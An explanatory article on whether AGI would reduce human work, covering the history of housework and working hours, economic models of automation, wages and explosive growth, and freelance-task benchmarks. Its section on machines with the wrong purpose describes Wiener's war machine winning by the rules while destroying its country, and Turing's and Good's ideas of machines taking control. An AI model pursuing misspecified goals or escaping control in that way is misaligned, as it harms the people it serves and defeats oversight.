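# Artificial general intelligence as a labour-saving device, and whether its arrival would go well for humanity

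## What the two questions mean and where they came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do all the tasks humans can do, at human level or better. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have asked two questions about it. The first is whether it would free people from work, and whether that would make them better off. The second is whether it would act in human interests. Both questions are older than the term AGI. Economists argued in the 1840s over whether machinery had lightened anyone's work, and by 1960 at least one mathematician had warned in print about machines that pursue the wrong purpose.

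### How much "general" covers

Definitions of AGI vary, sometimes within a single paper. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024), defines it in the abstract as able to perform all tasks that humans can perform, but in the introduction as able to perform all cognitive tasks. Under the narrower definition, AGI could diagnose a faulty boiler and order the part, but someone would still have to fit it. The gap between the definitions may be smaller than this suggests, because, as Korinek and Suh point out, computation also limits the automation of physical work. Walking over uneven ground, for example, feels effortless to a person but takes a machine a great deal of calculation.

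OpenAI uses a looser standard. Its 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Systems could meet this standard without outperforming humans at every job, and "economically valuable" seems to exclude much unpaid work, such as raising one's own children.

The labour question depends a good deal on how AGI is defined. If AGI means a system that can do most paid work, the question is the familiar one of whether people who lose their jobs to machines can find others. If it means a system that can do all cognitive tasks, the question is whether hands-on work could employ all the former desk workers, and at what wage. If it means a system that can do all tasks, and only then, the question is whether anyone needs to work.

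Even then, "able to do" doesn't specify the cost. If a machine can clean an office but costs five times a cleaner's wage, a person will still do the cleaning. The phrase also doesn't specify whether people will allow the work to be automated. Korinek and Suh note that a society may choose not to automate some work that it could, and they suggest some of the tasks of priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. The meaning also depends a good deal on how finely a job is divided into tasks. An American database of occupations lists teaching economics as one task, while Korinek and Suh break it down into preparing slides, grading problem sets, answering questions, reading students' facial expressions and much else. A system that did nearly all of these would be impressive but would still not replace the teacher.

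### What a labour-saving device saves

"Labour-saving" is just as loose. It can mean that a task takes less human time, as when a washing machine cleans a shirt, that people work fewer hours in total, as when they get Saturday off, or that nobody needs to do a task any more, as when a kitchen tap replaces carrying water. People who call AGI a labour-saving device may mean any of these. Spending less time on each shirt often doesn't reduce the week's work, but it seems obvious that it should, so the meanings are easy to confuse.

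Housework is the best-known case. The historian of technology Ruth Schwartz Cowan studied it in *More Work for Mother* (1983), and she gives the main figures in *Less Work For Mother?*, an article in the magazine Invention & Technology. Between 1920 and 1960 the average American household acquired a washing machine, a vacuum cleaner, a refrigerator, a gas or electric stove and running water. Time studies from the first three decades of the century had found that the average housewife did 50 to 60 hours of unpaid work a week, and studies half a century later found the same range. Laundry took 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964.

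Part of the explanation is that people washed more. Teenagers began to change their underwear every day instead of every weekend, and housewives put two fresh sheets on the bed each week instead of one. Cowan estimates that by the 1980s the average housewife washed about ten times as much laundry, by weight, as her mother had. The dates do not line up exactly, but these figures suggest that a pound of washing took roughly a tenth of the human time it once had, while the week's laundry took as long as ever.

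Work also came back into the home. Families that had paid a laundress or a commercial laundry bought washing machines, which housewives ran without pay. The vacuum cleaner arrived as the number of domestic servants fell from 98.9 per thousand Americans in 1900 to 58.0 in 1920. The car created new chores, because shops stopped delivering and children stopped walking to school.

Those who did save time were often other members of the household. In the interview *Is Women's Liberation A Myth?*, Cowan told Rebecca Coulter that many early factory goods had replaced men's domestic work. The iron stove burned less fuel than an open hearth, so men chopped less wood. Factory-milled flour ended the husking and grinding of corn, which men had mostly done, and gave women more elaborate baking to do. Running water relieved everyone who had carried buckets, including children.

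Later estimates qualify Cowan's account without overturning it. In *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009), the economist Valerie Ramey linked historical time diaries to modern surveys and found that women of prime working age did about 6 hours less housework and childcare a week in 1965 than in 1900, and another 12 hours less by 2005. Men's weekly hours rose by 13 over the century. For full-time housewives, the group Cowan mostly wrote about, the fall before 1965 was only a few hours. Most of the later drop came between 1965 and 1975, after the main appliances had spread and while married women were moving into paid jobs. In Cowan's figures, employed wives did about 35 hours of housework a week. Housework did eventually shrink, but its decline did not closely follow the arrival of the machines.

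### Keynes's forecast and the hours since

The suspicion that machines save less toil than expected goes back at least to John Stuart Mill's *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848). Mill thought it questionable whether all the mechanical inventions up to his day had "lightened the day's toil of any human being". They had let a larger population live the same life of drudgery, he wrote, and they had made fortunes for manufacturers and added to the comforts of the middle classes. But he believed that the proper effect of machinery was to reduce labour, and that it would do so once a country had just institutions and restrained the growth of its population.

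John Maynard Keynes was more confident about the timing. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), published during a depression, he predicted that living standards in what he called progressive countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. If there were no important wars and no great rise in population, humanity would by then have solved its economic problem or be within sight of doing so. People would share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, mainly because most of them would be unhappy with nothing to do. Before then, Keynes expected a temporary phase of what he called "technological unemployment", in which people find ways to economise on labour faster than they find new uses for it.

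Keynes's prediction about income was fairly accurate. A columnist for Project Syndicate (2014) judged the developed countries to be about as rich as he had expected. His prediction about working hours was badly wrong, at least for the United States. Ramey (2010), in *Trends in Time Use in Twentieth Century America*, estimates that American labour productivity grew eightfold over the twentieth century. Prime-age men averaged 50 hours of paid work a week in 1900, and with that growth they could have produced the same output in a little over six. In 2005 they still averaged 37. Women of the same ages had meanwhile added 18 hours of paid work, and average leisure for everyone between 25 and 54 was about the same in 2005 as in 1900. The gains went to other age groups. People over 65 had 14 more hours of leisure a week, while teenagers of 14 to 17 worked 18 fewer hours and spent the time at school.

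Other series fit Keynes's prediction better. Our World in Data (2024) reports that the average worker in rich countries worked 2,700 to 3,500 hours a year in the late nineteenth century and works 1,300 to 1,800 now, about half as many. Some of that drop may come from a change in who is counted. Our World in Data's *Annual working hours per worker* (2025) explains that the figures up to 1938 cover full-time production workers outside agriculture, while those from 1950 cover all employees and the self-employed, though its compilers still consider the older figures a good approximation. The series also starts earlier than Ramey's, and because it measures hours per worker, it doesn't capture the hours added by women who took up paid work.

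The timing of the fall in working hours matters as much as its size. In a chapter for the OECD, Oisín Gilmore traces the factory week's fall from between 60 and 90 hours in the nineteenth century to about 40 today. It dropped quickly after the First World War, when countries introduced the eight-hour day, and again when the five-day week became general. Since the 1950s and 1960s it has hardly changed, although productivity has kept rising. This looks more like a series of political settlements than a steady response to better machines. The World Inequality Lab, a research group on income and wealth, interprets the longer record in much the same way. WID.world's *Past and future trajectories for labour hours, productivity, gender inequality* (2025), a summary of the group's study, gives unions and working-class parties a critical role in cutting average hours worldwide from about 3,200 a year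 in 1800 to about 2,100.

The same study estimates that people took 35 to 40% of the rise in productivity as extra leisure. This percentage is correct only if one values every hour that people no longer work at today's productivity, so it is easy to misread as a partial success for Keynes. Over the period, output per hour rose about 23-fold and hours worked fell by a third.

Ramey argues that people didn't stop at fifteen hours partly because a higher wage has two opposing effects: workers can afford more time off, but each hour off costs them more in lost pay. In the American data the two effects roughly cancel. She adds that work may have become more pleasant, and that new goods, especially medicine, gave people more reason to earn. Keynes had foreseen part of the difficulty. He distinguished needs that people feel whatever their neighbours have from needs they feel only because they want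 to be ahead of their neighbours, and he granted that the second kind might have no limit. He expected the first kind to be satisfied soon, but the history of bed linen suggests that even ordinary wants grow.

It is unclear how far any of this applies to AGI, because employers still needed people for something throughout the period. Keynes thought technological unemployment would pass because people would find new uses for labour. If a machine can do every human task, it can do the new ones too, and whether anyone would still hire a person depends on relative costs. Weekly hours could then fall to fifteen, or to none, without anyone choosing leisure. This might be close to what Keynes had in mind if a household has another source of income, but it would mean unemployment for one that lives on wages.

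### Machines with the wrong purpose

The question of control has a shorter history. Alan Turing (1951) touched on both subjects within a few sentences in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He expected intellectuals to oppose thinking machines for fear of losing their jobs, but thought the fear mistaken because they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. He also thought that machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage people should expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, though he said very little about how this would happen.

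The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), rejected the idea that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put in. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) noted that programs that learned to play checkers could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. He then asked what would happen if a military put a learning machine in charge of nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, so it would have to learn from a war game with rules for scoring a victory. If those rules did not match what the country really wanted, the machine might well find a policy that won under the rules but led to the country's destruction.

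Wiener's more everyday example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The machinery does exactly what the owner specified, but he specified the wrong thing. The example is not very convincing as a disaster, since an owner who visits his warehouse can see the bottles. In Wiener's account, speed turns such a mistake into a catastrophe, because people can correct a bad instruction only if they understand what the machine is doing while there is still time to stop it, and a fast machine may finish before they do.

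Wiener also related the problem to labour by comparing machines to slaves. A slaveholder, he wrote, wants a slave who is both intelligent enough to help and subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He expected the same contradiction in machines as they improved. This analogy is weaker than the war game, because a slave has interests of his own before any master gives him an order, and the dispute is about whether a machine would come to have anything comparable.

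I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, extended the argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpassed every human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Korinek and Suh credit Good as the first to describe this "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His argument is therefore also about saving labour, in this case the labour of inventing. It assumes that each improvement is not too much harder than the one before, which Good did not show.

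Researchers now discuss Good's proviso and Wiener's war game as problems of alignment. An AI system is aligned if it pursues what the people it acts for intend. Alignment is separate from competence, since Wiener's war machine plays the game very well but is misaligned. An aligned system may still harm other people if those it acts for do not mean them well.

Misalignment matters most in an AI agent, a system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no human input between steps. A program that drafts a letter for someone to read and sign can have odd aims without much consequence, because the reader can throw the letter away. Replacing the person altogether removes that check. A system general enough to take over all human work would need to plan, deal with people, handle money and write software, and those abilities would also let it do a great deal of damage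 if it pursued the wrong goal. It would also take over the work of oversight, including auditing accounts, inspecting industrial plants and deciding when to switch a machine off. Whether its aims are likely to be wrong and how soon anyone could build it are separate questions.

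## What economic models predict when machines can do human work

Economists use a task model to work out whether employers would still hire people once machines can do the same jobs, and what would happen to wages and output. The model treats a country's output as the result of many tasks, such as reviewing a contract or laying a pipe. People can do all of the tasks, while capital, which includes machines, buildings and the computing capacity (compute) that AI runs on, can do some of them. Firms give each task to whichever is cheaper. As AI improves, more tasks pass from people to capital.

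### Tasks, prices and the labour share

These models' predictions depend heavily on how readily buyers switch between tasks when prices change, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. Suppose it is 0.5 and the price of legal research halves relative to everything else. Firms then buy about 41% more research, so their spending on it falls by 29%. They don't buy more because a case also needs witnesses and someone to argue it in court, which research can't replace. If the elasticity were above one, spending on the cheaper task would rise instead.

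When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, spending shifts towards the tasks that remain expensive. Output cannot keep growing without the bottleneck tasks, however cheap the others become. If people do the bottleneck tasks, machinery raises their wages, which is roughly how Korinek and Suh interpret the past 200 years. But automation also leaves people with fewer tasks to share, which pushes wages down.

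Automation can greatly reduce the labour share, which is the fraction of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital, even when the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker it replaces. If a machine does for 99 dollars what a worker did for 100, its owner collects 99 dollars that used to be wages, while the economy gains only one dollar.

### A worked example for 2030

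Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, apply the task model to the United States up to 2030. They sort workers into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs, about 62% of employment) and all other occupations, and they assume that AI affects only the cognitive ones. In their middle scenario, AI is relevant to 30% of the work people do, measured by pay. Firms use it on 40% of the occasions when they could, and each use cuts the cost of the work by 0.45 in logarithms, or about 36%. Since labour earns 60% of income, the gain in productivity is

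0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032,

or about 3%. The exact solution is 2.9%. At this stage it makes no difference whether AI replaces the worker (automation) or makes the worker faster (augmentation), because the cost falls by the same amount either way.

How easily firms can get new capital affects who receives the productivity gain. All income goes to either labour or capital, so the rise in wages, weighted by 0.6, and the rise in the rental price of capital, weighted by 0.4, must add up to that gain. If firms can get as much new capital as they want at the old price, the rental price doesn't change and the whole gain goes to wages. Dividing the productivity gain of 0.032 by 0.6 gives 0.054, a wage rise of 5.5%. Owners of capital earn more in total only because they own more of it.

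If capital is slow to arrive, firms that want to automate bid up the price of existing capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in its rental price. In the example, the rental price then rises by 4.6%. Subtracting 0.4 × 0.045 = 0.018 from the exact productivity gain of 0.029 leaves 0.011, and dividing that by labour's 60% share gives a wage rise of only about 1.9%.

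The full simulation adds the time displaced workers spend looking for jobs and a small boost to research. The table gives the results for three scenarios at the start of 2030, with wages and GDP shown relative to their paths without AI.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
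| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage | 0 | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

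Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say they cannot yet rule any of them out. They also surveyed the American public, whose median answers imply something close to the middle scenario. Even that scenario would be unusual. Growth would exceed the 4.7% that the United States reached in 1999, at the height of the dot-com boom, and the labour share would fall nearly as much in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980.

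In the extreme scenario, the average wage rises even as the labour share falls, because output per worker grows by more, in proportion, than the labour share shrinks. But the 9.7% rise in the average wage covers only people who still have jobs, and fewer people do. Total pay is only 0.5% higher than it would have been without AI, while the income of capital is 81% higher. Electricians and builders gain roughly what managers and programmers lose. A transfer of about 9% of GDP would make up the cognitive workers' losses and still leave everyone else more than 20% ahead, but whether a government would make it is a separate political question.

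### How far to trust the scenarios

Whether the average wage rises or falls depends on how fast the supply of capital responds, which nobody has measured for AI. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with the same technology but a capital stock that grows by 1%, instead of 3%, for each 1% rise in its rental price. The average wage then ended 9.2% below the no-AI path. With unlimited capital, and again the same technology, it ended 30% above. They chose 3%, although five years of saving at historical rates would supply less, arguing that investors all over the world finance compute and that it can be built in a year or two. That seems reasonable for data centres, but it produces a higher predicted wage than a lower figure would.

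The headline unemployment figure also depends partly on how quickly employers are assumed to cut pay, which is uncertain. In the extreme scenario, if cognitive wages could fall freely, they would end 42% below their no-AI path, with hardly any extra unemployment. If employers almost never cut them, wages would end slightly above that path and 24% of cognitive workers would be out of work.

The model omits catastrophic risks, politics, business cycles and financial crises. It also omits any rapid advance in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030. Robotics is the most important omission for labour, because the 33.6% rise for non-cognitive workers depends on AI not automating their work. The model also assumes, optimistically, that a laid-off programmer who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full wage from the first day. But it leaves out further improvement in the tasks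 that machines already did before 2024, which might add to growth and help sustain the labour share.

The publisher, the Anthropic Institute, is part of Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude. The estimate of AI's present reach comes from data on how people use Claude at work, and the economists used Claude as a research and writing assistant. They state that the views are their own. An AI developer has an interest in people believing that AI will be powerful and that the gains could cover the losses. However, the equations are standard, and anyone can change the assumptions in a public version of the model. Anton Korinek also co-wrote two of the works on full automation discussed below, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected researchers.

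### The race between automation and capital

The 2030 scenarios stop well short of AGI. Korinek and Suh ask what happens on the way to full automation. They rank tasks by complexity, which they interpret as the amount of compute a machine needs to do them. Labour can do every task, but capital can do only those below a frontier that moves up the ranking over time.

A small example shows what this does to wages. Suppose that one machine does as much of an automatable task as one worker, and that there are ten machines for every worker. At first no task is open to machines, so the machines stand idle and each worker produces one unit. With an elasticity of 0.5, Korinek and Suh's production formula then gives the following:

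| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

In the table, wages more than quadruple as machines take over the first 70% of tasks, because workers concentrate on the tasks that only people can do and have plenty of machinery for the rest. Then so few human tasks remain that workers crowd into them. Once about 91% of tasks are automated, there are as many workers per human task as machines per automated task. Further automation sends some workers back to tasks that machines already do, where they earn the same as a machine. So wages can collapse before machines can do everything, even after a long period in which automation raised them.

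The table holds the number of machines fixed. In practice, automation makes capital more profitable, so people build more of it and labour becomes scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. In a version of their model where some tasks always remain that only people can do, the outcome depends on what fraction of the remaining tasks machines take over each year. With the numbers they use in their simulations, capital grows by 18% a year in the long run. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks a year, wages grow by 2% a year. Faster automation raises wage growth until machines are taking over 9% of the remaining tasks a year. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth, and above 18% they collapse.

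The 18% limit should be treated with caution because it assumes that, in a fully automated economy, a machine produces output worth half its cost every year. If it produced output worth 30% of its cost instead, the same formula would give a limit of 8%.

If there is a most complex task that people can do, machines will eventually be able to do it, and wages will then collapse regardless of how much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate this with full automation after 20 years and after 5 years, a range taken from a 2023 estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. In the 20-year case, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are over. In the 5-year case, they collapse after about three years. In another simulation, AI automates many tasks in a short burst but a long tail of human tasks remains. Wages still collapse, but they start to recover around the ninth year, when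 enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again, which might be too late to help a 55-year-old worker much.

People who doubt that the tasks will run out usually point to new kinds of work, and there is good evidence that these have appeared in the past. In the estimates by Acemoglu and Restrepo that Korinek and colleagues use, new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones in the United States between 1947 and 1987, but over the next 30 years there were only about half as many new tasks as automated ones. Korinek and Suh argue, however, that new jobs are new combinations of old abilities. Writing prompts for an AI system, for instance, consists of deciding what one wants, putting it into words, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before. Once machines have all the abilities, they can do the new jobs as soon as these appear. This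 seems right about the end point, but it doesn't help predict when we would reach it, because a list of today's tasks may badly understate the work that comes up in the meantime.

### What a worker is worth in compute

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that each kind of work can be done with some finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit. The amount needed might be enormous for some work, such as doing a therapist's job as well as a person does it. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale who discloses a seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

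His main result is that once AI systems do all the bottleneck work, a worker on automated tasks earns the value of the compute they free for other uses. An extra worker contributes nothing else to the economy, so no employer will pay more than that, and competition between employers keeps the wage from falling below it. The compute freed is the amount AI would need for the most compute-intensive task the worker can do.

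In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income goes to zero without any fall in wages. For example, if an economy has 100 workers, each replaceable by compute that rents for 50,000 dollars a year, and exactly enough compute to replace them all, total income is 10 million dollars and workers get half. If the compute grows 99-fold and its price per unit stays the same, total income rises to 500 million dollars. Workers still get 50,000 dollars each, but together they now get 1% of the total.

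Figures in Trammell and Korinek's review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025) give a rough idea of how long Restrepo's long run might take to arrive. They take an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations a second, and calculate that the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million brain-equivalents if software were as efficient as the brain. That stock has been doubling about every ten months. At the same pace, it would match a world workforce of four billion in about seven years, capping the labour share at a half, and would lower the cap to 1% about five and a half years later. With a brain estimate of 10^18, at the top of Restrepo's range, both dates would be about eight years later. This is not a forecast, since AGI does not exist and chip production may not keep doubling, but it suggests that the long run need not be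 very long.

Comparative advantage implies that people would still have useful work even if AI could do it too, but it doesn't determine what that work pays. David Ricardo showed that two countries gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. By the same reasoning, people might specialise in some tasks and leave the rest to AI. Restrepo answers that the number of people is fixed while compute keeps growing. If only people did some of the bottleneck work, its output would stay the same while the output of everything else grew, and it would become worthwhile to use compute for the bottleneck work as well. Similarly, in textbook trade theory, a very large country ends up producing both goods and setting their relative price. People's wages would then equal the rent of the compute their work replaces, which could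 be high or low.

Some work might stay with people. Restrepo calls work supplementary if the economy can keep growing without it, and suggests hospitality, crafts, live performance and customer support as examples. Society might leave these jobs to people because the compute is worth more elsewhere, but they would have to pay less than the cost of automating them, or someone would automate them. Trammell and Korinek are a little more hopeful about work in which the customer wants a human being, such as childcare, sport or religious services. They note that total spending on horses and sailboats never approached zero after engines displaced both. But spending can hold up even as the number of horses falls. Korinek and Suh find that reserving a large enough set of jobs for people could keep wages growing, but they assume that society keeps those jobs reserved even when the machine is plainly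 the better judge.

### Whether wages end above or below today's

Restrepo argues that AGI cannot leave workers as a group poorer than they were before it. Suppose that 1% of the workforce moved to a zone without AGI and produced things the way people used to. They would make what they made before. If that were more than they earn outside the zone, moving them there would raise the economy's output, and a competitive market would already have moved them. So their pay outside must be at least as high. This guarantee covers only workers' total pay, and Restrepo shows that particular workers can suffer a sudden loss when software becomes able to do the last task for which employers still needed them, especially if compute is plentiful and firms adopt each advance at once. If compute is scarce, the change is gradual.

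Korinek and Suh reach the opposite conclusion. In their calibration, the wage falls by nearly two-thirds, from about 1.40 today to 0.50 under full automation. The results differ because of what the workers in the zone would have to bring with them under each set of assumptions. Restrepo starts from an economy with no compute, where people do everything, so the workers need only their own skills. In Korinek and Suh's model they also need today's machines. Each unit of labour would use about 4.6 units of capital to produce about 2.1 units of output. After full automation each unit of capital can earn 0.5 elsewhere, so renting 4.6 units would cost 2.3, more than the workers' entire output.

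Trammell and Korinek call the same mechanism labour-depleting technology, in which robots become so profitable that investors stop buying the equipment that makes people productive. Restrepo grants that his argument fails if anything besides compute and human skill is scarce. He expects the damage to be limited, because AGI would also help produce more of whatever is scarce. Real workers need tools, buildings and land, so his guarantee does not seem to protect today's wages.

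Korinek and Suh's two-thirds is not necessarily correct. Trammell and Korinek point out that today's data on output and income fit many versions of such a model equally well, even though those versions predict quite different wages after full automation. The data describe how people and machines work together while people are still necessary, so they contain very little information about how many machines it will take to replace a person.

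Wages could rise above today's level in several ways. If machines are close but imperfect substitutes for people, a growing stock of machines makes labour more productive, and wages rise quickly even as labour's share of income goes to zero. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as the existing population, wages return to their earlier level once investors have supplied the extra capital. If their skills differ, the total pay of existing workers rises, although those who compete most directly with the newcomers may lose. General improvements in technology could also raise wages under full automation, by making workers more productive along with the machines that do the same jobs.

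Limited supplies of land and minerals can hold wages down. Trammell and Korinek doubt that they would stop growth soon, because natural resources earn less than 5% of income and humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth. If resources keep a 5% share and only capital becomes more productive, their formula predicts that wages will rise only if the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is below 20. Today's machines easily meet this condition because they are far less interchangeable with people, but a machine that could do every human job probably would not. In Korinek and Suh's simulation with a 10% resource share, wages peak after about ten years even though there is always work that only people can do.

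The fall in the labour share is therefore a much firmer result than any prediction about wages. Trammell and Korinek find one clear exception, in which machines can build more machines without help but people are still needed to make consumer goods. It holds only if the elasticity of substitution between machines and people in making those goods is exactly one. Even if wages rose, then, people who live on them would receive a shrinking share of a much larger total income.

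### Who would buy the output

When workers earn so little of the total, owners of capital in these models buy what the machines make, either to consume it or to turn it into more machines. But the models assume that prices adjust until everything sells. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot produce a slump in which laid-off workers spend less, shops sell less and employers lay off more people. The models therefore don't rule out a shortage of buyers during the transition years, when it would matter most.

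In the long run, the more serious concern is whether people would save enough to finance machines that build more machines. Trammell and Korinek argue that saving could not fall fast enough to prevent growth from accelerating as machines improve, because the return on saving would keep rising, unless people lost nearly all interest in future consumption as they got richer. People who live mainly from capital now save more of their income than wage earners do, so a shift of income towards capital would probably raise saving. Other economists have modelled the opposite case, in which retired people own most of the capital and spend it.

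### Whether automated research makes growth explosive

All these results concern machines that make goods. Machines that do research might set off the self-improvement that Good imagined, and growth would then keep accelerating. In the most extreme models, output becomes infinite within a finite time. Nobody expects this literally, and the economists take it to mean that growth would speed up until some limit outside the model stopped it.

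Whether growth explodes depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. A widely used estimate by Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors implies that 1% more research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about a third of a percent. Suppose machines do the research but people are still needed in production. A 1% improvement in technology then brings 1% more output, capital and research, and the extra research improves technology by another third of a percent. The next round adds a ninth of a percent, and the process dies out. If 1% more research improved technology by more than 1%, each round would be larger than the last and growth would explode.

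When machines also do much of the production, each round is stronger because the extra capital produces more output, which adds more capital. Under Trammell and Korinek's condition for this case, Bloom's estimate implies a growth explosion once capital accounts for more than two-thirds of production. When machines can do all the production, the condition implies an explosion whatever the estimate. The prediction of an explosion therefore depends less on the estimate for AGI than it does for automated research alone.

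Bloom's figure may also be too low for AI. Trammell and Korinek report an estimate of three-fifths after correcting for the fall in researchers' average ability as the research workforce grew. This fall would not occur among copies of the best AI system. Trammell and Korinek also report figures above one for software and about five for semiconductors. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek extend the condition to a model in which better chips and better software both increase the number of virtual researchers. Korinek and colleagues cite this result as an example of explosive acceleration driven by research.

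There are good reasons to be cautious about these figures. Experiments may have to be done one after another, in which case a million researchers would learn little faster than a thousand. Research may also need data that only real economic activity produces. If every invention became obsolete within weeks, companies would have less reason to pay for inventions. The estimates for software and semiconductors also assume that neither field benefited much from progress in other fields.

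Bottlenecks in production also limit what research can do. In the extreme scenario of the 2030 model, AI performs 30% of human tasks. With the model's elasticity of 0.5, making those tasks completely free would raise productivity by at most 49%. Korinek and colleagues note that Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume an even lower elasticity. If it were 0.2, the ceiling would be 28%. Even in the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because it enlarges the research budget only in proportion to the GDP it adds, and the benefits take decades to arrive. Korinek and colleagues consider this a likely lower bound because they left out the feedback from research to automation that could produce an explosion.

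Restrepo's model assumes that AI can do all production and research, yet it predicts no growth explosion. Output grows faster than compute by a fixed multiple, and he assumes that compute grows at a steady rate. Trammell and Korinek instead let people reinvest output in more capital, so a richer economy builds machines faster. The disagreement is therefore more about factories and power stations than about intelligence. Growth can feed on itself if a tenfold increase in output leads to roughly ten times as many new chips, but not if chip production grows at a rate that doesn't depend on output. Restrepo's assumption may be closer to the truth over a few years, because chip plants take time to build. Over decades, an economy run by machines seems likely to use its growing output to build more of them.

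Economic statistics so far show no sign of take-off. The economist William Nordhaus tested for signs such as accelerating growth or a rapidly rising share of information technology in capital, and Trammell and Korinek report that updating his tests to 2025 gave the same negative result. This is evidence against a take-off already under way, but much weaker evidence against a future one that begins with automated research, because AI systems could do most of their improving inside a few companies before output elsewhere changed much.

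## Tests of how much paid work AI systems can do

Economic models have to assume how many tasks AI can do and how much each use saves. Researchers have tried to measure both. In some studies they give an AI system a complete piece of paid work and ask whether a customer would accept the result. In others they time people working with and without AI.

### Freelance projects

To build the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI recruited 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The index contains 240 projects in fields such as architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

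In the test, an AI agent receives the client's brief and files and produces its own version of the work. Three people compare the agent's version with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, a commercial product named Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects in 240. The six were mostly small jobs, together worth 1.2% of the total value. Many failures were basic. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of all AI deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes included sound editing, logos, written reports and code for interactive charts.

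By mid-2026 the best score was about six times higher. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives scores of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5's score was initially 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators had scored only 218 of its projects before the US government restricted access to the model, but it would have reached 14.6% even if it had failed all the others. Fable 5 also leads the public results table, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which does not include newer models such as Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

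Part of this rise comes from giving the agents more resources. In 2025 each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. In 2026 the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and agents had up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A separate AI critic also reviewed each piece of work, and the agent kept revising until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. This seems a reasonable way to test what a well-equipped agent can do, but it makes it harder to tell how much the models themselves have improved. It also costs money. If an attempt cost $100, a 15.8% success rate would mean spending $633 for each acceptable project, about the average price of the human work and three times the median.

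The automation rate is also hard to compare with human performance. The professional's version counts as a success by definition, and the freelancers chose which samples to sell. A second freelancer with the same brief would presumably fall short some of the time, so a score well below 100% might already match ordinary human work. On the other hand, evaluators spent an average of only 11 minutes on each deliverable, so they may have missed faults that a client would later discover. They agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the work failed, and two judges who each accepted 3% of it at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

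### Whether AI can check the work

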